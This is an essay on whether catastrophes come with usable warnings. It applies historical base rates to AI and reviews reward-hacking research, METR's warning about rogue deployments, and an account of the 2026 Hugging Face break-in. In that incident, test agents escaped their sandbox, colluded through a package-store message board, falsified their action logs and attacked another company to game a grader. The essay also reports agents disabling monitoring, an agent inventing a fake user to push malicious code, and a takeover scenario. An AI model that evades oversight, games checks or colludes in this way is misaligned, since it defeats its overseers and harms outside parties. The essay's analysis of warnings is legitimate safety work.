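The second group may also not have made a mistake. One question asked whether the river was likely to overflow the next time it rained heavily, and a river that has just come through a severe storm without overflowing does seem a little less likely to. The drop in the group's estimates looks large only because the Seveso had flooded Milan 104 times between 1976 and 2016, so one storm without a flood should have lowered them only slightly.

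Hurricane Dorian was a near miss for Florida, where it never made landfall. When de Wolf and colleagues questioned 255 of the same residents again months later, their average worry score for flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but their estimates of the probability and cost of a flood had not changed significantly. The study had no comparison group that hadn't been through the scare, so even the fall in worry may only mean that people worry more when a hurricane is approaching.

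### Do false alarms stop people listening?

Officials often fear that if they give too many false alarms, people will ignore the real one. If that is true, they have a reason not to warn of some real risks. Roulston and Smith extended the cost-loss rule to account for this effect. In their simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold for issuing a warning, so half respond if forecasters warn only at 50% or above. When protection is very cheap, the best threshold is then about 58%, instead of nearly zero. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

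But the argument for a high threshold is weaker for rare disasters. Forecasters are hardly ever 60% sure that one is coming, so if they wait until they are, they will almost never give a warning. In the versions of the model with rare events and very impatient users, raising the threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5%.

The evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 onwards caused more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12–29% more expected deaths. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents of the south-eastern United States took protective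 action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their impressions of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the real one, which would explain why the real rate did not predict their behaviour.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while Lim and colleagues used people's own accounts of what they do. Casualty counts are more reliable, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Evidence from hurricanes is closer to Lim and colleagues' result. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon reports that researchers found this false alarm played only a minor part in whether they left for Hurricane Fran later that year.

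False alarms may also make people delay acting rather than refuse to act. A resident of Carnation, a Washington state town whose emergency siren has a history of false alarms, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Waiting a few minutes may be sensible before a hurricane, but it may be fatal before a flash flood.

People seem more likely to heed warnings that include a probability. *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2015) describes an experiment in which Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington had volunteers decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. False alarms made the volunteers less willing to follow advice, but they followed it more often when the forecast included a probability. Someone told there is a 10% chance of ice has no reason to feel deceived when the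 roads stay clear.

### Predictable surprises

Most of these experiments tested individuals, but organisations have further reasons not to act. In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins divide leaders' failures into three stages: they don't recognise a threat, don't give it priority, or don't mobilise people against it. They attribute these failures to psychology, organisation and politics. People give too little weight to the future and prefer to avoid a small, certain loss today. Information is scattered across departments. Small groups that would have to pay for prevention lobby against it, as American airlines did against stricter security before 2001.

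Bazerman and Watkins's account explains why leaders might depart from the cost-loss rule even when they know about a danger. The airlines, for instance, would have paid for much of the extra security but borne only part of the loss from an attack. But the account is based largely on disasters that had happened, and showing that leaders could have foreseen a disaster doesn't prove they should have paid to prevent it. Deciding whether they should have also requires estimating what prevention would have cost and what else they could have done with the money.

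## How specific are the warnings about AI?

The best-known warnings about AI describe a kind of catastrophe, usually a loss of human control, but not which system will cause it or how. A narrower warning is that AI systems trained to earn a high score will pursue the score instead of the intended goal. Researchers have repeatedly confirmed this mechanism in the past decade. Warnings that name a developer, a measure and a time are rare. No warning published before July 2026 seems to have identified the weak point that AI agents at OpenAI used that month to break into another company's computers.

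### From Wiener to the Hinton Lectures

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in the journal Science in 1960 that anyone who uses a machine that people can't interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener stated a condition for safety but made no forecast, so no event could prove him wrong.

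In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good predicted, wrongly, that somebody would probably build a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task by the end of the century. He reasoned that such a machine could also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good also thought human survival depended on building one early, so his paper is at least as much a recommendation as a warning.

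In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They called for the risk to be treated as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war, but did not specify a probability, date or cause. Unlike most general warnings, the statement was signed by several of the people best placed to act on it.

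The second International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, is much longer and more cautious. It treats loss of control as a possibility that experts disagree about, and it recommends no particular policy. Later research could contradict parts of its account of the evidence, but the report does not predict a catastrophe.

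Hinton and Paul Christiano made bolder statements in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk within six to twelve months, according to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026). Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Demonstrating a reliable method of control would refute Hinton's second claim.

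Christiano's prediction has a deadline, but three years without a takeover would not refute it, even though most people would see it as a false alarm. If "high" means 30%, he gives a 70% chance of no takeover by November 2029, while a sceptic who puts the risk at 3% gives a 97% chance. By Bayes' theorem, reaching that date without a takeover would multiply the odds that Christiano is right rather than the sceptic by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, which is a modest reduction.

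He also described how a takeover might proceed. An AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the system could confuse the public about who was to blame (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This is more specific than the 2023 sentence, but it covers what a hostile system would do, not where the first failure would occur.

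### The score and the goal

Wiener's worry became a technical one when researchers began to train systems by reward, where a program scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system to score higher. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues described "reward hacking", in which a system earns the score without doing the job. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and learns to shut off its camera. They expected such tricks to become more likely as systems became more complex and had more strategies available.

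Later that year OpenAI published a real case. It had trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites this case as an early example of the behaviour behind the July break-in.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, all then at OpenAI, measured the problem in 2022. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then generated many answers to each question and kept the one that an imitator rated highest. Let d measure how far this selection moves the answers away from what the original model would have written. The stand-in's score for the chosen answers, R, followed roughly

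R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the imitator. R rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back where it started at d = α/β, even though the imitator's own score keeps rising. A little pressure on an imperfect score therefore improves the answers, and a lot of pressure makes them worse.

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns small tricks goes on to larger ones. They trained it on a series of tasks that it could game, first by flattery and eventually by altering a checklist. They then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that calculated its reward, though they had never trained it to do this. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also edited the tests that would have exposed the change. A version of the model without this training did not rewrite the code in any of 100,000 trials.

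The evidence from 2026 comes from ordinary training rather than a staged experiment. OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward, so the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating of this kind had increased during training runs that contributed to the model responsible for most of the July break-in. The company says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour, which is fair, since an increase in cheating during training doesn't prove what caused the break-in.

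These results make the warning about scores as well supported as the Thiokol engineers' warning about the booster joint, and probably better, because many groups have reproduced the effect. They don't show that the effect will cause a catastrophe. Most of the cheating OpenAI finds is simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website, and the company says it has fixed the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. It also points out that users often want a shortcut, so the habit is hard to train away completely.

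### Who named a developer, a measure and a time?

The closest thing to an actionable warning before July came from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". METR defined a rogue deployment as a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not yet make such a deployment very hard to shut down, but expected that to change substantially "in the coming months". METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists the assessment among its publications, so it was available before the break-in.

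METR had good evidence because it had seen the models' private reasoning, and it sent each company its own confidential report. It named four developers and gave a rough time. It recommended regular assessment by outsiders, which was feasible but would not have contained any agents in July. METR planned its own next assessment for late 2026. It did not publicly identify a weak point like the one the agents used. Its report was therefore a fairly loose mechanism warning that came close to being actionable.

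The conditions of METR's access may have softened what it published. Each company could remove or disguise information about itself, and could withdraw without outsiders knowing it had taken part. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Warnings about new technologies have often depended on insiders, and an outsider who needs a company's permission to investigate is in a similar position.

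| Warning | Developer named | Measure proposed | Time given | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | None | Be sure of the machine's purpose | None | General |
| Good, 1965 | None | Keep the machine docile | Twentieth century | General |
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | None | Make the risk a global priority | None | General |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | None | None in particular | None | General |
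| Amodei, Christiano and colleagues, 2016 | None | Several technical safeguards | None | Mechanism |
| METR, spring 2026 | Four | Regular outside assessment | "The coming months" | Mechanism, close to actionable |
| Christiano, November 2026 | None | None in the published accounts of his lectures | Three years | General, with a mechanism as its reason |

Christiano's warning may still reach someone who can act on it, because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

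### The July break-in

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some of the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent, a copy of a model working on a task with computer tools, was supposed to have no contact with the other agents or the internet.

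METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which included an investigator from the research group Redwood, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. The report attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model was built by OpenAI for internal research and not intended for release.

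The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grading program worked, so that they could fool it. METR found that they had already worked out a way to generate the answers within hours. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the program would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Early accounts assumed that the agents had wanted the answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, for example, described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions.

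Impossible tasks contributed heavily to this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task can only score by cheating, and these agents rarely gave up.

Earlier writers had foreseen much of this. The cheating fits the mechanism that Amodei and his colleagues described ten years before. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which Denison and colleagues had seen on a tiny scale in 2024. METR had warned that agents inside these four companies might act without anyone's knowledge, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The fit isn't perfect, because OpenAI had started these agents itself,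 but they did nearly everything after that without its permission.

The main surprise was that the agents cooperated. Researchers had already studied how AI agents might collude, including by hiding messages in innocent text, but OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an attack that nobody had authorised. One investigator first thought a few agents had escaped separately, but then found that agents were assigning one another work and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating spread from training in which it had deliberately let agents work together. Someone who knew only the theory of reward hacking would have predicted that each agent would cheat for itself.

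Christiano described a second incident from 2026, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented another user to argue that the code was reasonable. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attacks did not become less frequent, though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This supports a different part of the warning, Hinton's point that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it.

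### Signs inside OpenAI

The most specific information about the July break-in existed inside OpenAI before it happened. The company's technical report gives the sequence:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet through it. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the notes, and some of the forbidden internet access.
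- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity made the package store crash. OpenAI took it offline the next day, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the routes it knew about.
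- On 7 July the tests resumed. The next day the agents found a new route and rebuilt the message board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

By the definitions used for earlier disasters, most of these are signs rather than warnings, since nobody is known to have written that the agents might attack another company. The finding of 27 June came close to a warning, because it correctly identified the weak point eleven days before the agents used the same system to get out again. But it did not reach senior leaders. OpenAI says that those in charge of the response in early July did not know about the message board or see its significance. Similarly, the FBI's calls to the Democratic National Committee got no further than a help desk.

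OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but adds that this is clearer in hindsight. That is a fair point, because alarms about unusual network activity are probably common in a laboratory that tests hacking, and most must turn out to be harmless. Even so, if a week's pause in the test would have cost $1 million and a break-in $50 million, the cost-loss rule favours pausing whenever the chance of a break-in is above 2%.

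A feasible measure also existed. After the incident, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which checks agents' actions in its products, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. OpenAI did these checks itself, on an attack it already understood. METR and Redwood did not examine how well the safeguards worked, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

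### Was it foreseeable?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's argument that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its testing environment was flawed, and ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before. The complaint also alleges that the company told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

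OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes the company's spokesperson as saying that it takes the problem seriously and has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying such behaviour. The reply supports OpenAI's complaint of unfair treatment better than it rebuts the claim that the problem was foreseeable, since it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem if every major laboratory had identified it.

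Bonta's word "foreseeable" covers two claims, however. One is that the agents would cheat and try to escape their test environment, and the evidence for this is strong. The other is that they would break into an outside company. The best evidence for this is that in May, agents in other training runs had gone to Hugging Face and used other people's exposed login details there. OpenAI has found no sign that this was connected with the July attack, and it isn't clear whether anyone at the company noticed it at the time. The figure of 80 suggests that OpenAI had plenty of notice, but also that most losses of control had not led to anything like the July attack, which may be why staff saw no need to stop the test in June.

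The court has not yet tested any of this. Japanese judges drew opposite conclusions about Fukushima from largely the same documents. The answer here may also depend on how specific a prediction the law requires.

### Did anyone act on the warnings?

Most of these warnings were not ignored. OpenAI worked on reward hacking for a decade and fixed most of the cases it found. When its package store was attacked early in July 2026, it responded within a day, closed the routes it had discovered and told the software's maker about the flaw. After about two days it restarted the tests with agents that had learned to look for other routes. Its response was inadequate, like that of the dam owner who repairs the spillway but leaves it too weak.

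OpenAI's response after the break-in was much larger. By 25 July it had stopped all work on the research model and locked away the model's files. It delayed some training runs and promised better isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and far more computing power for monitoring the models' reasoning. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said it would slow the development of new abilities if its safeguards fell behind. People disagree about whether such incidents usually bring lasting change. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, so at least some of the protection was still inadequate.

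Governments have acted too, mostly on the general warnings. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. These measures are close to what METR had asked for in the spring. But the commitments are voluntary, and the value of the audits will depend on whether the auditors can examine unreleased models and publish what they find.

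Since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in, the European Commission has had binding powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report in The Next Web. Legislators passed the underlying law in 2024, before the attack, so they were responding to general warnings. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, the Commission can inspect the models that companies sell but not the kind of test from which the July agents escaped.

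## Would an AI catastrophe more likely be unpredicted, or predicted and ignored?

If an AI catastrophe happens, someone will almost certainly have predicted it in general terms, and someone will probably have described roughly how it would happen. It is much less certain that anyone able to prevent it will have had a usable warning in time. Past disasters can give us only rough odds, because none closely resembles an AI catastrophe.

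### What is already settled

People have already warned in writing that AI systems could escape human control or help terrorists make weapons, among many other dangers. Any catastrophe of these kinds would have had a general warning, whatever the historical record shows. An AI catastrophe would be unpredicted even in kind only if no researcher, campaigner or novelist had thought of that type of harm. This happened with HIV, but writers have imagined robot uprisings since the 1920s, so the chance of it happening with AI is perhaps 1 or 2%.

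If a catastrophe follows an actionable warning, whatever people did was not enough, so they "ignored" the warning in the broad sense. History is useful only for estimating how specific the warning is likely to be and whether people are likely to try to respond.

Successful prevention also raises the share of catastrophes that come without an actionable warning. Suppose that 100 dangers would each become a catastrophe if nobody acted, and that 60 of them get an actionable warning. If people prevent half of those 60 and none of the other 40, 70 catastrophes remain, and 30 of them (43%) had a warning. If people instead prevent 90% of the 60, 46 catastrophes remain, and 6 of them (13%) had one.

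### Laplace's rule

Suppose that k out of n past catastrophes had a warning. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the probability that the next one will have a warning at

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule is the same as adding two imaginary cases, one with a warning and one without, which prevents a short run of identical results from producing certainty. After a single catastrophe that had a warning, the plain frequency is 100%, but Laplace's rule gives 2/3.

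The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if every possible warning rate p, from 0 to 1, seems equally likely at the start. For example, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing twelve warnings in twelve cases is p¹². Weighting each possible rate by that chance gives an average of

∫p¹³ dp / ∫p¹² dp = (1/14) / (1/13) = 13/14,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues found forecasts before all twelve of their weather disasters, so the rule gives a 13/14 chance, or about 93%, that the next such disaster will be forecast. With the stricter count of ten out of twelve, the chance is 11/14, or 79%.

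The 93% figure transfers poorly to AI. Laplace's rule assumes that the next case is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and the earlier ones were all storms. Meteorologists have watched thousands of storms and publish forecasts for the whole planet every day, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. An AI system, unlike a storm, may also behave differently because someone is watching it.

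Laplace's rule gives very different estimates when applied to other surveys: 62/63 (98%) for Whaley's surprise attacks, 6/155 (4%) for recessions forecast in April of the year before, and 1/90 (1%) for the large earthquakes that exceeded the hazard map. The rule can correct for having few cases, but someone still has to decide which cases are relevant.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no past cases are a good basis for estimating the probability of human extinction caused by AI. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since even car accidents have no single correct reference class. But car insurers who choose different data might get estimates that differ by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried extinct animals, the industrial revolution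 and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The spread of estimates supports them. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) examines the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, will cause human extinction by 2070. Different ways of choosing and combining reference classes gave starting estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff still considers the exercise useful, because it gives a reason for concern that doesn't depend on speculation, and because most of the classes put the chance of extinction at no more than 50%.

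The objection applies less to whether an engineer speaks up and whether a manager listens. Both depend mostly on people and organisations, which have behaved in similar ways in rocketry, banking and nuclear power. The objection still applies to whether anybody can find the weak point in advance, because that depends much more on the technology.

Three reference classes seem relevant. The first is recurrent hazards. An AI catastrophe could belong here if it were a larger version of a failure that had already happened many times, as a record flood is a larger version of an ordinary one. For instance, AI systems often cheat on tests, and researchers watch for it. Someone would then very likely have warned of the mechanism beforehand. But New Orleans had flooded before, and the public warnings about the city still did not mention the weak floodwalls.

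AI is also a new technology, so past accidents with technology are relevant. Engineers gave actionable warnings before the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Aloha accidents, but nobody seems to have warned of the faults that caused the Comet crashes or made the Castle Bravo explosion so large. With warnings in three of five cases, Laplace's rule gives a 57% (4/7) chance of a warning before the next accident. If Boeing's alert about the Aloha aircraft was only routine maintenance advice, the count falls to two and the chance to 43%. The five accidents also aren't a fair sample, because writers picked them for being instructive.

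An AI system that hid what it was doing would resemble an enemy planning a surprise attack. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In Whaley's cases, the victims of surprise attacks always had some warning but often got the details wrong. AI developers have an advantage over most such victims because they can read much of what their systems write while working.

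| Reference class | Mechanism warning | Actionable warning |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent hazards | 75–95% | 40–70% |
| New technologies | 50–75% | 30–60% |
| Surprise by an adversary | 50–80% | 15–40% |
| Equal weight to each, rounded | 60–85% | 30–55% |

These ranges are judgements, and so is the decision to weight the classes equally.

Differences in size also limit the comparison with past disasters involving new technologies. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, and all of them were epidemics, wars or famines. If an AI catastrophe were that large, disasters such as Challenger, which killed seven people, would be too small to compare with it, and the new-technology class would include no others of similar size.

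The same essay points out that AI shares features with the causes of epidemics and wars. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate. Pandemics may therefore be a better comparison than rockets. There were years of general warnings before COVID-19, but specific ones came only after the virus had begun to spread. If AI follows that pattern, the lower end of the range for actionable warnings is more realistic.

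### Odds for the four outcomes

Dividing the odds among the four outcomes also requires an estimate of how often people respond to a specific warning but do too little. In the best-documented cases, people usually took some action. Thiokol set up a task force on the booster joint, Louisiana began writing an evacuation and rescue plan, and OpenAI closed the routes it had found before restarting its tests. A reasonable guess is that people would make a real but inadequate attempt in 60–75% of cases with a specific warning, and do nothing useful in the rest.

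| Outcome, if an AI catastrophe happens | If "specific" means a mechanism warning | If "specific" means an actionable warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning at all | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Only a less specific warning | 15–40% | 45–70% |
| Specific warning, and the response fell short | 35–65% | 20–40% |
| Specific warning, and no adequate response | 15–35% | 5–20% |

Somebody would more likely than not have specifically predicted the mechanism of an AI catastrophe. If a usable warning must also have reached someone who could act, the single most likely outcome is that none did. If a general warning were enough, at least 98% of AI catastrophes could be called "predicted and ignored", but that would be little evidence of how well anyone had understood the danger.

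*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives a reason for stating probabilities as ranges. Two people with different theories of AI may both have expected everything that has happened so far, so we can't tell from the record which of them is right. They may also draw opposite conclusions from the same news. If a new model finds many security flaws, one may conclude that AI is becoming uncontrollable, and the other that governments will now take the danger seriously.

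The essay goes too far when it suggests that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of such a record would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But uneventful years are much weaker evidence against the view that AI will become dangerous only once it passes a level of ability that it hasn't reached.

### Do these odds make a catastrophe more likely?

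The probabilities in the table apply only if a catastrophe happens, and the table doesn't estimate how likely that is. In a late 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. Both estimates are consistent with the table. With a 60–85% chance of a mechanism warning, the probability of an extinction that somebody had specifically predicted is about 1.8–2.6% using the AI expert's estimate and about 0.2–0.3% using the forecasting expert's.

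As in the example of 1,000 hazards, a warning is evidence of a coming catastrophe only if people give it more often when the danger is real. General warnings about AI might well exist whether or not a catastrophe is coming, because the idea of machines turning on people is old and popular. If so, they are weak evidence. A test result that researchers would rarely get from a safe system is much stronger evidence.

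### Could everyone miss the important part?

Lukas Gloor, who writes about AI risk, thinks people may be overlooking something that will seem obvious later. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, he gives examples of his own mistakes. He expected COVID-19 to spread far more in countries without lockdowns, because he didn't foresee how much people would avoid one another once they knew the hospitals were full. He also didn't foresee that a product like ChatGPT would suddenly make the public and politicians take AI risk seriously.

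Gloor's third example is the most relevant. Early writers on AI risk put a lot of effort into whether a very intelligent system, locked in a computer with no internet access, could talk or trick its way out. Companies instead connected their systems to the internet for profit, long before the systems were that intelligent. He says he knew of nobody who had highlighted this possibility. If people had, he thinks they could have started work earlier on safety tests that would trigger an industry-wide slowdown.

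Gloor thinks that in each of these mistakes, forecasters can predict one quantity well, such as infections or AI ability, but forget that the world will react to it. They then picture a future in which hospitals overflow but restaurants stay full. He suggests writing out detailed scenarios to expose such contradictions.

He admits that he may be describing hindsight bias, and one reply gives a reason to think so. Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, answered that in 2015 he and Roman Yampolskiy had discussed the financial incentive to deploy ever more capable systems, and that he did so again in 2018. Escape from confinement was only one of several routes in his 2018 diagram. He conceded that he had missed some details, including how companies would release their models. Another reader had bought the book that contained the 2018 chapter and read much of it without seeing that chapter.

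So somebody had predicted much of what Gloor thought everyone had missed, but the prediction hadn't reached even people who were looking for such things. Much the same happened to Abdelwanees Ashoor's paper on the valley above Derna. If an AI catastrophe follows this pattern, historians will find a warning that described the mechanism, and the people in charge will truthfully say they had never heard of it.

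Gloor's examples also suggest that outsiders overestimate how passive people will be. One commenter calls this "sleepwalk bias", the habit of imagining future disasters in which nobody reacts to obvious danger. Correcting for it would shift some of the probability in the table from no adequate response to a response that fell short.

### Smoke but no alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects signs of danger but doubts that they will ever be clear enough to make people act together. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, he describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors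 who pretended not to care.

Yudkowsky concludes that people often fail to act on signs of danger because they're afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt the danger. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks AI will produce many warning signs like the smoke, and that experts will always be able to argue about what they mean.

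Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. But these examples are only about timing, and Yudkowsky picked them because the experts were wrong.

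Gloor thinks the release of ChatGPT showed that Yudkowsky was mistaken in at least one important way, because many experts changed their minds afterward. But the experts still didn't all agree, so Gloor and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how much agreement would count as an alarm.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page written in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People used to say that the world would surely take notice if an AI system lied to its makers or tried to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares write that systems have since done both in tests, and that the response has been "a collective shrug". They see two obstacles to a clear warning:

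- A system weak enough for people to stop may never do anything unmistakably alarming. A system that could defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt beforehand.
- A disaster caused by a weaker system would not prove that a superintelligent one is dangerous. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against the next one.

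Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would learn the right lesson from a disaster. Biosecurity experts had long worried about leaks from laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. Researchers still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone was reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which most countries didn't do. A shock also tends to help whoever already has a plan. After the 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to.

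The events of 2026 count against the "collective shrug". The lawsuit and the agreement on outside auditors that followed the Hugging Face break-in were a much stronger reaction than Yudkowsky and Soares described a year earlier, though far short of the halt to the most advanced AI development that they want. The agreement also fits their claim that a shock moves people towards measures already prepared, since METR had already proposed something similar.

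Neither text implies that an AI catastrophe would be unpredicted. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there would be many warnings, but each would be open to dispute, and people would respond weakly or late. That response would be the main danger, so agreeing in advance on which test results should stop a project would help more than better forecasts.

### Failed predictions of doom

Many sceptics point out that people have often predicted that technology would end the world, and it never has. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) makes this case carefully. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. In 1950 Leo Szilard popularised the idea that "cobalt bombs" could make the Earth radioactive for years. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation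 in the 1970s, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* predicted collapse from pollution and exhausted resources. Fears of nuclear winter followed in the 1980s.

Landau-Taylor thinks these episodes follow a pattern. Careful thinkers show that a technology could destroy civilisation under certain assumptions. Others then drop the assumptions and say it will happen soon. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, without anyone having settled the argument. He accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own merits, and that technology is becoming more destructive. But because demand for stories of doom is so high, he thinks people should insist on a complete argument before believing the next prediction.

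Landau-Taylor's history is less one-sided than it first appears. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation, but bombers did destroy large parts of many cities. Nuclear winter is untested because there has been no large nuclear war, though Landau-Taylor cites evidence against it from burning oil wells and forest fires. He also says that wealthy countries solved most of the pollution problem by requiring cleaner technology in the 1970s, and that industry replaced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those look more like heeded warnings than false alarms. Such a list also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

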